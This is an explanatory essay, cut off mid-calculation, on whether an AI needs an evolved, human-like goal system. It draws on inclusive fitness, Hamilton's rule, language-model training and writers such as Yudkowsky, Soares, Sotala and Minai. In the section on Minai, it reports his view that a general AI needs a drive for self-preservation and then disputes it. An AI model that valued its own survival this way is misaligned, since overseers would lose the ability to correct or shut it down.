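# Whether an AI needs a goal system like the one evolution gave humans

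## Goal systems, inclusive fitness and the question

One question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence is whether a machine as generally intelligent as a person must also want things in the way a person does. The question arises because natural selection produced human intelligence and human wants in the same animals over the same long history, so it is not obvious whether one could exist without the other. Some authors hold that general intelligence requires a goal system like the human one. This necessity claim has several versions. Others answer that no good argument establishes this and that other designs could serve the same function.

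*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists motives that would be unsurprising in any evolved creature, even an alien one. They concern food, air, temperature, physical effort, injury, disease, predators, reproduction and the protection of offspring. A member of an intelligent social species might also show loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. Most people would recognise some of these motives in themselves. The dispute is over whether a machine needs motives like these.

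### Goals, drives and rewards

An agent's goal system consists of the parts that determine what it pursues and how it ranks outcomes. For example, a woman choosing a flat wants low rent, a short commute and a quiet street. No flat offers all three, and she decides that a quiet street is worth a forty-minute train ride. Her goal system includes both these wants and whatever ranks the options. *Goals and Meta-Goals*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), defines a goal system more narrowly, as a set of top-level goals plus the subgoals that derive from them. Under that definition, a goal system is inconsistent to the extent that achieving one top-level goal sets back another, which is roughly the problem the woman faces in choosing a flat.

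An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. If a man saves for the fare to see his daughter, saving is an instrumental goal and her company is a final one. If she moved in next door, he would stop saving for the fare but still want to see her.

In *Re: ethics is knowable*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2001) used "supergoal" for events that a mind views as desirable in themselves and "subgoal" for events desirable only as a means. Yudkowsky added that one can always redescribe an idealised goal system without subgoals, leaving only individual decisions that each rest on a prediction about long-run results. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a book about a reasoning program named NARS, sorts goals by source. Original goals come from outside the system, and the system produces derivative goals from them. This distinction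 differs from Yudkowsky's because a goal's source does not determine whether an agent pursues it for its own sake.

A drive is a built-in tendency to seek or avoid something, such as hunger, pain or curiosity. A hungry person goes to the fridge without calculating nutrients. Writers on AI have also used the word more loosely. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote two early papers on the subject, used "basic drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the term unhelpful because it suggests a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He points out that people wouldn't normally say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing one is a useful instrumental goal for many people.

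A reward function is the rule that scores what a learning agent does and so shapes its behaviour. An owner who gives a dog a biscuit whenever it sits on command, and nothing otherwise, is applying a reward function. The owner sets the rule, but the dog already had an appetite for biscuits before the training began.

General intelligence is the capacity to acquire and use skills across a very wide range of tasks. Someone who moves abroad can learn the language, the bus routes and a new trade. A pocket calculator is better than she is at long division but can't learn any of these things. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a related sense, to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition concerns how well an agent pursues its goals, whatever they are.

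### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that lead to more offspring then become more common over generations, without anybody planning it. If owls catch fewer of the paler mice in a sandy field, later generations of mice will be paler. Behaviour can change in the same way. If mice that freeze at a passing shadow leave more young than mice that go on eating, and the tendency to freeze is heritable, that tendency will spread.

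Biologists call an organism's expected number of offspring its fitness. Much animal behaviour is hard to explain if only offspring count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes several examples. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls that draw the predator's attention to themselves. Sterile worker ants spend their whole lives caring for the queen's young and have none of their own. A vervet that kept quiet would benefit from the others' warnings at less risk to itself, so quiet monkeys should outbreed callers until no callers remain.

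In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, the biologist Hamilton (1964) started from parental care, which was not considered puzzling. A gene that makes a parent feed its young can spread because each of the young has an even chance of carrying a copy. Hamilton noticed that a gene for helping other relatives, such as a sister, can spread for the same reason. A full sibling also has an even chance of carrying a copy, a half-sibling has a one in four chance, and a first cousin has a one in eight chance.

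Inclusive fitness is an organism's own reproductive success plus its effects on relatives' success, weighted by relatedness. This short version omits a step in Hamilton's full definition, which first removes the effects of neighbours' help or harm from the organism's own offspring count. The definition then adds the help and harm that the organism itself causes to its neighbours, multiplied by relatedness.

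The stripping prevents double counting. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, illustrate this with species in which some individuals delay breeding and help raise their relatives' young. A helper may later breed and have helpers of its own. The extra young that result should be credited to those later helpers, and a biologist who also credits them to the first helper will overestimate the benefit of helping.

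### Hamilton's rule

For a single helping trait the accounting comes down to one inequality, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. Selection favours the trait when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and *c* is the number the helper gives up.

Suppose a trait leads an animal to help a full sibling, so that the sibling gains three offspring and the helper loses one. Relatedness is 0.5, so the left side of Hamilton's rule (rB > C) is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The right side is 1, so the trait spreads. Counting gene copies gives the same result. The helper's lost offspring would have had a one-half chance of carrying the helping gene, so the expected loss is half a copy. Each niece or nephew has a one-quarter chance of carrying it, so the expected gain from three is three quarters of a copy.

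If the recipient is a half-sibling, selection works against the trait instead, because 0.25 × 3 is only 0.75, less than the one offspring the helper loses. When helping means one fewer offspring for the helper, selection favors it only if the recipient gains more than two offspring for a full sibling, four for a half-sibling or eight for a first cousin. Hamilton wrote that in the model's world nobody would die to save any one person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers.

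By the same reasoning, selection limits selfishness. It can favour taking from a sibling only if the taker gains more than half of what the sibling loses. If an animal gains two offspring by taking from its sister and its sister loses three, selection favours the taking, because 2 is more than 0.5 × 3.

Field studies support the general pattern. Helper birds in various species assist relatives far more often than unrelated pairs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Japanese macaques tend to defend close kin.

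All of this describes which traits spread through a population, not what any animal has in mind. Biologists classify an act as altruistic by its effects on reproduction, whatever the intention, and they apply the word to insects that presumably have no conscious thoughts. An animal also doesn't have to recognise its relatives or calculate *r* to help them. A bird that feeds whatever chicks it finds in its nest will mostly feed its own, although cuckoos exploit this behaviour by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

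Hamilton's 1964 rule holds even for machines. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) reports that the rule always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve in robots whose artificial genomes evolved under selection. It did so although the robots' genes interacted in ways that biologists usually assume genes don't when they apply the rule.

Hamilton wrote that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness", and Wild and West write that selection makes organisms look *as if* they were designed to maximise it. Hamilton's rule leaves open whether people actually aim at fitness.

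Some criticisms of the theory are fair. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) grants that the most general form of the rule is close to a tautology. Birch compares it to saying that whoever gets at least 270 electoral votes wins a US presidential election, which is true but doesn't help forecast the result. Birch still thinks the general rule is valuable for sorting explanations of why a trait spread, but recommends versions with stronger assumptions for prediction.

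Inclusive fitness makes sense as a property of a single organism only if the effects of different neighbours on reproduction simply add together. This is probably never exactly true in nature, though it can be close enough when selection is weak.

The argument was still going in November 2026, when Wild and West defended inclusive fitness against "folk inclusive fitness", a replacement proposed by Fromhage and colleagues that adds back the costs and benefits an organism receives from its social partners. Wild and West reply that the proposal rests on a misreading, because the original definition removes only what is unusual about an individual's social surroundings and keeps the population average. The two sides disagree about which quantity organisms appear designed to maximise, but their dispute does not change the difference between what selection favours and what an animal intends.

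### Training a language model

Much of the current debate about machine goals concerns language models, which acquire their abilities in a different way. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in connected layers. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust it to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the objective as the sum, over every position in the text, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. For the text "she put the kettle on the stove", a model that gave "stove" a probability of 0.1 scores about −2.3 at that position, and one that gave it 0.5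 gets a better score of about −0.7. Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

Developers then usually train the base model on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that they use reinforcement learning. A reward function scores the model's outputs, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores can reflect human preferences, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, or they can come from checking whether an answer is correct, which suits mathematics and computer code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, stresses that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

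Gradient descent does the adjusting. It measures the network's error on a small random batch of examples and works out, for each adjustable number (parameter), whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with a new batch. For example, suppose there is only one parameter, *w*, and the error is (*w* − 3)². If *w* starts at 0, the error is 9 and the slope is −6, so raising *w* lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new value of *w* is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the error drops to 5.76. Another step brings *w* to 1.08 and the error to about 3.69. The steps shrink as *w* approaches 3, where the slope is zero.

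Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. They began as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusted them over 15.6 trillion tokens of text, according to *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No engineer told the model what any word meant. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so it can settle where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. According to a textbook chapter published by Manning, the method isn't guaranteed to find the best solution but still works remarkably well. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the same kind of small steps, using the reward instead of the prediction error.

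## How selection for fitness gave humans many separate drives

Hamilton's rule does not specify what animals want. An animal might leave many descendants because it wants descendants and works out how to get them. Or it might want only food, warmth and sex, and leave many descendants because those wants usually led to offspring where its ancestors lived. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1992 for the second explanation, for humans as well as other animals. In their terms, organisms are adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. An organism executes an adaptation by behaving as the feature disposes it to.

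### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. A biologist could ask how this raises her fitness, but Tooby and Cosmides would rather ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that liking matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene, the long epoch before farming. Selection acted on Susan's ancestors and left her with a taste for salt, and that taste leads her to salt her eggs.

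An adaptation can produce behavior that looks like careful planning. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which reaches its prey by choosing its direction at each moment according to whether it can see horizontal lines. This simple rule takes it around obstacles, even when the detour hides the prey from view. The spider seems to study the ground ahead before making a detour, but experiments found no planning.

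The human liking for sugar and fat is the usual example of an adaptation that no longer has the effect it was selected for. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that fifty thousand years ago this liking led people to the scarcest and most important foods. A scoop of ice cream now holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything those people could find. Taste buds still respond as they did then, so a person who likes chocolate plans to get some, eats it, gains weight, and may have fewer dates and fewer children as a result. Overeating became common too recently for selection to have changed the taste. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't change shape when someone uses it on a flat-head screw, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind.

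A person who wanted descendants above all else might still eat too much sweet food out of ignorance or weak will. Contraception is harder to explain this way, because people use it in order to prevent pregnancy. Okasha describes a relevant test by the psychologist Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the food unattractive. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing to get the food, but if it continues, the pressing is only a habit. By a similar test, people do not want sex as a means to offspring, because they still want it when it won't produce any.

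Contraception does not always lower fitness. A couple who stop at two children may raise both so well that they have more grandchildren than a couple who have six and lose most of them. But some people who could easily raise children choose to have none, and it is hard to see how that serves their fitness unless they help their relatives raise many more children than they otherwise would.

### Why selection did not make fitness a goal

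Selection favours only reproductive success, yet it did not produce people who want only that. *Thou Art Godshatter*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from November 2007, describes what such people would be like. They would have sex only to conceive. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would give up sweets once sweets became harmful. A woman past menopause would look after her grandchildren until she was too ill to be of net help, and then kill herself.

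Part of Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and the concept is easy to get wrong. Chimpanzees share 95 per cent of a person's genes, by Yudkowsky's figure, but relatedness depends only on genes that vary within the population, which is why a sister counts as one half. Biologists have begun to understand the full range of causes of reproductive success only in the last century, and arguably only in the last fifty years. An early human who tried to maximise inclusive fitness without this knowledge would have done badly.

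In principle, selection could have given organisms both the goal of reproducing and the knowledge needed to pursue it. An organism might be born believing that fatty food usually helps it to reproduce, and drop the belief when circumstances changed. Yudkowsky argues that an animal that wants to reproduce, and knows that starving animals don't, will eat even without a separate drive to eat. This is his answer to people who object that such an animal would starve. Similarly, an organism without a separate drive for curiosity will investigate if it knows that investigation often brings unexpected benefits. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that an organism that pursues only fitness is possible, but that selection was unable to produce one.

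Humans evolved many separate drives rather than a single goal of fitness because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before human ancestors could reason about distant consequences. Selection had to build on those earlier brains, since it works in small steps and can't rewrite the whole design at once, as a programmer could. Such an animal can learn which tree has sweet apples, but it can't work out that eating sugary fruit in autumn leads to body fat, survival through the winter, mating in spring and offspring in summer. Genes that made sweetness rewarding spread because the immediate reward led animals to eat fruit, which tended to result in offspring much later. Sex, nest-building, driving off competitors and helping siblings became rewarding in the same way.

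When human ancestors began to reason about consequences more generally, they used this ability to plan how to get rewards they already wanted, such as food and sex. This took far less change than rebuilding the brain around a concept of fitness. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce real fitness maximisers. He does not test this history directly, but his main premise, that selection builds on what is already there, is ordinary biology. The backward human retina, which he mentions, is a familiar example.

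Tooby and Cosmides go further and doubt that any computational system could have fitness as its goal. They argue that a learner has to tell success from failure, and that success at judging distance has little in common with success at avoiding infection or choosing food. These successes share only a good effect on fitness, which an individual can't observe. For example, a woman in early pregnancy can't safely test which foods would harm the foetus. Over thousands of generations, women whose nausea kept them away from such foods left more descendants, who inherited the nausea. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that the mind needs at least as many specialised mechanisms as there are recurring tasks with different standards of success.

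This argument applies to a creature that must learn during its life what serves its fitness, but not to Yudkowsky's imagined creature, which is born knowing this. That creature would need inborn knowledge of everything that human drives now encode about food, infection, mates and children. It would inherit just as much as a human does, but its inheritance would be many beliefs that serve one want instead of many separate wants.

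### Vicarious selectors

The psychologist Donald Campbell used the term "vicarious selectors" for internal signals that stand in for natural selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of a poisonous berry that tastes bitter. Natural selection might eliminate an animal that can't taste the bitterness by letting it eat the berry and die, but an animal that can taste it spits the berry out before the poison can kill it.

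Heylighen traces such selectors back to the first cells, whose membranes let food in and kept poisons out. A swimming bacterium changes direction when food gets scarcer or poison gets stronger. Humans have many selectors, including pain, smell, hormones that track energy reserves and stress, immune reactions, and the brain chemistry behind fear, curiosity and attachment.

Each of these is a proxy and can go wrong. Some sweet fruit is poisonous, and an animal that relies on sweetness alone will eat it. Selection removes animals that often make such mistakes, and over time it has added new selectors that correct the errors of older ones. Campbell described the result as a nested hierarchy. For example, pain makes a walker pull back from a thorn. A newer, more abstract selector lets a walker who sees a thorn bush imagine the pain and go around. In humans the upper layers also include beliefs,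 learned associations and social norms.

Heylighen stresses that this system never adds everything up into a single score. Each selector deals with its own part of the situation on its own timescale. A person who comes home tired and hungry has to choose between cooking and going to bed, but has no common unit of fitness for comparing them. Heylighen describes the process as a sort of discussion between selectors in the "global workspace", a hypothesised forum in the brain for conscious thought.

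That last step is more speculative than the account of bitter berries. It is also a claim about mechanism, so the person's behaviour could still be described in other ways. Someone who recorded the tired person's every choice for a year might find one ranking of outcomes that fitted nearly all of them. The ranking would summarise the person's behaviour, but the brain need not contain it. It also wouldn't have to be a ranking by fitness, which none of the selectors on Heylighen's list detects directly.

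### Whether people care about fitness at all

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people do not optimise for inclusive fitness and regularly give up some of it for other things. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does better at what the enjoyment did for their ancestors, such as leading them to safe places with plenty of food. The module would also exactly offset any loss in their attractiveness to mates. Soares says he would refuse the offer, although someone who cared only about fitness would accept it.

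In a second, more drastic offer, the person dies now and an entity made from the same atoms does everything physically possible to spread that person's genes. This would be about the best offer imaginable for a fitness maximiser, but Soares expects most people to find it abhorrent. Soares adds that being killed and replaced is only part of the problem. Soares would gladly make way for an entity that used those atoms to pursue Soares's own considered values, partly because it would probably bring Soares back.

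These cases rely on intuitions about offers that nobody has ever received. A defender of the fitness view might say that a built-in refusal was good for fitness because ancestors who agreed to die in return for a promise were usually cheated. That may well be true, but it supports Soares, because it explains the refusal by an aversion that selection left behind rather than by the person calculating what would be best for their genes.

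Soares doubts that parents care about their children's genes as such, even though parental love looks like better evidence that people care about fitness. He agrees that many people want children and love them very much, but most parents would presumably go on loving their children if the children moved into silicon and left their genomes behind. This example is weaker than the others because no ancestor ever had children without DNA, so past selection doesn't settle whether "fitness" should cover only copies of the DNA or also copies of the same information in another form.

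Some people defend the fitness view by saying that organisms maximise *expected* fitness, with expectations suited to the environment in which their ancestors evolved. They compare organisms to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which maximised the value of its position by executing instructions. But Deep Blue calculated that value and used it to choose moves, and people don't seem to calculate an expected number of descendants when they choose what to do. The defence also risks making the theory untestable, because if a person who deliberately stays childless is maximising expected fitness, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it.

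Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, agrees that people don't pursue fitness but denies that fitness was ever the target. On Sotala's account, selection favours particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Sotala illustrates this with a breeder who owns 100 moths and likes pale ones. One gene controls their colour, and it has a light version and a dark version:

| Moths | Number | Number the breeder uses |
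|---|---|---|
| Two light copies | 36 | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 8 |

The 100 moths start with 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation has 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The light version has a fitness of 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and the dark version has a fitness of 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. The two fitness values measure how much the breeder favoured pale moths. Sotala notes that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting.

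In nature, the favoured trait can also change. When soot darkened English cities, birds found dark moths harder to see, and dark moths became more common. When the air cleared, pale moths came back. Selection can also reduce average fitness. Suppose a few bushes grow trunks and shade their neighbours. Plants with trunks will become more common, but once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that the bushes had put into fruit, and the average plant leaves fewer offspring than before.

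Sotala also thinks contraception is a poor example of people departing from what selection favoured. The wish for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby needs years of care. Some foraging peoples have also long limited their families by infanticide, which fieldworkers among the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded after 54 of 141 births. Foragers have to carry small children when they move and tend to have fewer of them than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala infers that selection gave people separate wishes for sex, for children and for looking after children, along with many others, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. People today weigh the same wishes in new circumstances. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any.

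A good reply to the moth example is that the breeder chooses a colour and the fitness figures follow from that choice, whereas in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. This stays true when the favoured colour changes from pale to dark and back. It is therefore reasonable to call reproductive success the criterion, as long as this doesn't imply that selection has a goal. Sotala's evidence about families is more persuasive, but it is compatible with most of what Soares says. Sotala accepts that a drive can persist after its effect on reproduction has changed. The two still disagree about how far modern behaviour has departed from what selection favoured, and about what that implies for AI training.

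### When biologists treat organisms as maximisers

Biologists often talk as though animals pursue fitness. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say they want the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. Okasha thinks this wording is harmless if everyone understands that it explains why the behaviour evolved. The bee has no such desire and is responding to its hormones.

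Paternotte (2020) distinguishes whether selection maximises something from whether it produces individuals who act *as if* they maximised something. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has done much of the work on the as-if question. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, argue that when selection has reached an equilibrium, organisms should look like rational actors who pick whichever available trait gives them the highest inclusive fitness. Unlike inclusive fitness, a simple count of offspring would not work as the thing they maximise, because it depends partly on help from neighbours, which an animal can't control.

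Like inclusive fitness, this result requires effects that simply add together, and sometimes they don't. Suppose an animal that cooperates gives its partner two extra offspring, but when both cooperate, each gains three. Two of the three are clearly due to the partner. The third exists only because both cooperated, and there is no obvious way to decide which animal to credit. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (2014) finds that in such cases one can still define a quantity that individuals act as if they maximised, but it is no longer fitness or fecundity. The paper calls the comparison with a maximising agent formally correct but unattractive in these cases.

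Later work has given Grafen's side some support. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, reanalysed models in which other researchers had looked for maximisation of inclusive fitness and not found it. Levin and Grafen did find it when they assumed that individuals mix their possible behaviours according to probabilities. Even so, defenders of the as-if claim do not present it as an exact law. Wild and West, for example, call it an "incredibly useful approximation".

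Okasha also argues that biologists can treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if they can assume that its traits evolved because they all contribute to the same end, the organism's fitness. He calls this unity of purpose, and it sometimes fails. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y. This helps the X chromosome spread but leaves the male with far less sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This benefits the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, but not the ant.

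Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any pup that lacks a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, though the killing could not be explained as serving a goal of having offspring. Cases like these are exceptions because most of an animal's genes benefit from the same outcomes. Levin and Grafen use the phrase "parliament of the genes" for the majority's tendency to suppress genes that work against it.

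An animal can have many separate drives and still have unity of purpose in this sense, as long as drives such as hunger, fear and affection all spread because they raised the fitness of the animals that had them. Okasha says explicitly that he is not claiming that biological unity produces unity in a person's mind. For example, a woman torn between a career and a third child may have genes that do not conflict at all.

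### Fitness or the drives as the model for a machine

*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* (2016) distinguishes two uses of the word "fitness". Biologists use it to describe how populations change, and also for a goal that explains how the parts of an organism work together. This double use makes it unclear what a machine would need in order to have a goal system like the one evolution gave humans.

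An AI might need a counterpart to fitness, the criterion that shaped humans from outside. For a language model, the nearest thing is the prediction error or reward function its developers used in training. Every trained model has had something of this kind, so this requirement is easy to meet. Or an AI might need counterparts to hunger, fear, curiosity and affection, which operate inside a person and which the person acts on. This is a much stronger requirement. A network could be trained for years against a single criterion without developing anything like these drives, and an engineer could write several of them into a robot by hand without any selection.

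## What the claim says and the argument from a single example

Some people who say that an AI would need a goal system like the human one mean that it would have to want what people want. Others mean only that it would need the same kind of machinery, with many built-in drives, even if it used them to pursue something no person has ever wanted. An argument for one of these claims may not support the other.

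### Four versions of the claim

The *same-goals* version is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would want roughly what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject this version, list several common forms of it in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. In one form, a smart AI would be conscious, so it would care about pain and pleasure and feel for others who suffer. In another, it would value novelty, because a mind that never explored would get stuck. In a third, it would value fairness, because cheats lose trading partners.

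According to the *same-architecture* version, an AI's goals could be quite unlike ours, but it would still need built-in drives and feelings that serve as proxies, as hunger and pain do in people. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes a claim close to this, that a small set of directives the system did not learn must ground all its later goals. Its human examples are self-preservation, getting resources and social connection. For a machine, it suggests keeping its computations intact, securing energy or "fulfilling a base-level programmed purpose". That last option is broad enough to include a program built to route parcels, which has nothing like hunger or fear.

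*Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026) defines the task of building general intelligence as building a system that makes the best decisions in a space of needs. This is a reasonable way to set up a research project, but it doesn't show that projects that define the task differently would fail.

The *same-origin* version is that something like natural selection must have produced the AI's goals. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists a related idea among possible requirements for general intelligence, that human thinking is robust because selection filtered variations over millions of years. Bakshi does not decide whether a machine would need such a history.

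Finally, the *some-goals* version requires only a goal system of some kind. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". Sutton thinks language models lack one, because predicting the next token doesn't affect which token comes. Patel answered that a model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton agreed that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof. So even people who accept this weak version can disagree about which systems have a goal system.

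Ma and Narayanan (2026) give a reason for the some-goals version in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. An agent can't work towards anything unless it ranks some situations above others, and a system that only predicts has no such ranking. But they count emotion and the ability to invent new goals as features of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general. They write that "an uncaring computer algorithm that only does as instructed could be intelligent", provided it achieves its goals effectively.

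### Impossible, difficult or unlikely

Each version can also be stronger or weaker. The strongest form is that a general intelligence *cannot exist without* the feature, which one working counterexample would refute. A weaker form is that such a machine is *hard to build without* the feature, and this could be true even if someone managed to build one. People have rowed across the Atlantic, for example, but the crossing is still much harder without an engine.

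Another weaker form of the claim is that general intelligence is unlikely to arise without the feature. Suppose the usual training methods tended to produce drives in any system that became clever enough. AIs without drives would then be rare, even if an engineer could easily build one on purpose.

Ma and Narayanan make a similar distinction about whether intelligence needs a body. They expect the first artificial intelligence will probably have one, because it is hard to make a simulated world rich and consistent enough to learn in, but they still think intelligence without a body is possible.

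### An AI with two hundred wants

An imaginary AI from *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* shows that some of the four versions of the claim can be true while others are false. The AI has 200 different wants, none of them human. One is for a kind of symmetry that people wouldn't particularly care for. Another is for code that uses memory elegantly, a preference that gradient descent instilled because it once helped with a goal the AI has since outgrown. The AI combines all its wants into a single score and picks the action with the highest expected score. If an action turns out worse than expected, the AI corrects its predictions without feeling pain.

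If an AI like this could be generally intelligent, then general intelligence would not require human goals. It also would not require an origin in natural selection, unless gradient descent counts as a kind of selection. The example would not refute the claim that an AI needs some goals, because this AI has many.

The same-architecture version is harder to judge. The AI has many separate wants, as people do, and its liking for elegant code is a proxy that is no longer useful, like the human taste for sugar. But it has no feelings, and it reduces everything to one score, which Heylighen thinks people never do. Anyone who defends this version therefore has to say which parts of the human goal system an AI needs.

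Conversely, a warehouse robot with hand-written drives, such as a hunger for electric charge and a fear of stairs, would have something like the human architecture without human goals or an evolutionary history.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer their AI as an illustration and do not predict that anyone will build it. Describing a machine is also much easier than showing that it would work. The example clarifies each version of the claim but doesn't refute any of them.

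### Minai's statement of the claim

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, gives one of the clearest recent statements of the same-architecture version in *Bounded Alignment* (2025). Minai lists hunger, thirst, the mating urge, curiosity and emotions, and writes that "These drives are a critical component of any generally intelligent agent". Minai describes a hierarchy in which a few primal drives, notably self-preservation, give rise to more specific ones, such as avoiding risk and seeking dominance. In humans, the hierarchy extends to ambition and the desire for social approval. Minai thinks that an agent without curiosity, a sense of self-preservation and a need to achieve its own goals could not succeed in a dangerous, changing world.

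Minai does not expect machines to share human goals. Artificial agents won't have kin the way animals do, or face the same poisons and injuries. Minai thinks they may end up with values people can't understand.

Minai defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf in almost all the situations it meets. An agent that acts on its own behalf already has interests of its own, so the definition includes much of the conclusion. If general intelligence means only a broad capacity to acquire and use skills, a system that could learn any trade but worked only for others might qualify. Minai would then need a separate argument that this system must care about its own survival.

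*Bounded Alignment* gives the example of a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant. Such a robot would constantly meet situations that nobody had foreseen, and it would be worse than useless if it had to ask for instructions each time. Minai concludes that it must be motivated to pursue goals it has generated itself.

This is right about instrumental goals. An attendant whose job is to keep a resident comfortable has to realise without help that it should close the window, but it can work that out from its job. The example doesn't show that the attendant must also want survival for its own sake.

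### The argument from a single example

Minai also wants research on artificial general intelligence to learn much more from the only general intelligence that already exists, that of animals and especially humans. In its simplest form, the argument from this example runs:

1. Humans are the only known general intelligence.
2. Human intelligence works through evolved drives.
3. So any general intelligence needs such drives.

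Premise 1 is easier to dispute now than when Minai wrote, because AI systems do skilled work in more and more fields. Anyone who counts them as generally intelligent has a second example. Including other animals, as Minai does, adds less support than it seems to. Bats, bees and octopuses all have drives, but natural selection also gives drives to animals that nobody would call generally intelligent, such as worms.

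Premise 2 is true in at least one sense, since hunger, fear and affection plainly influence what people think about. Mitchell (2021) makes a stronger claim in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describing human intelligence as a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and adding that "it's not at all clear that these attributes can be separated." If reasoning and desire are parts of one mechanism, an engineer who tried to copy only the reasoning might fail to reproduce either.

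There is some evidence that reasoning and drives can be separate in machines. *Artificial Id* (2026) reports an artificial controller that developed an adaptive drive, tied to the consequences of its actions, without general-purpose reasoning. It also describes the reverse in current AI agents, which can reason about many subjects but rely on outside software to organise their objectives, evaluate their results and determine when they stop. This evidence does not show whether reasoning and drives could be separated in a human brain.

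Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if every general intelligence must work the way the only known one does. A single example shows that a design is possible, but not that it's required. Humans also start life as babies, breathe oxygen and sleep, and the same reasoning would prove that an AI must do so too.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a comparison in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of their online supplement. Someone who knew a lot about biological arms but had never seen a robot arm might expect one to need soft skin to bend and veins of oxygen-rich fluid to power it. Human arms have skin and blood for real reasons, but those reasons mostly concern what was easy for evolution to build. A metal robot arm powered by electricity works well without blood. Similarly, they write, a submarine moves through water without swimming.

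The comparison is a good answer to the argument as it stands, but it leaves open whether drives are like blood. A robot arm doesn't need blood because it runs on electricity, but it still needs some source of power and some way to bend. An AI can use something else in place of drives if they are like blood, but not if they are more like having a source of power at all. We are confident about arms because we understand the mechanics and have built many of them, but nobody understands general intelligence nearly as well.

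### How much one example is worth

A single example might still make the necessity claim more likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that general intelligence requires drives, then learns that the one known general intelligence has them. If drives are required, she was certain to find this. How much the finding should raise her estimate therefore depends on how likely the example was to have drives even if they weren't required.

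Imagine first that the example came from a random collection of workable designs, and that only 20 per cent of these would have drives if drives were optional. Her new probability should be

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

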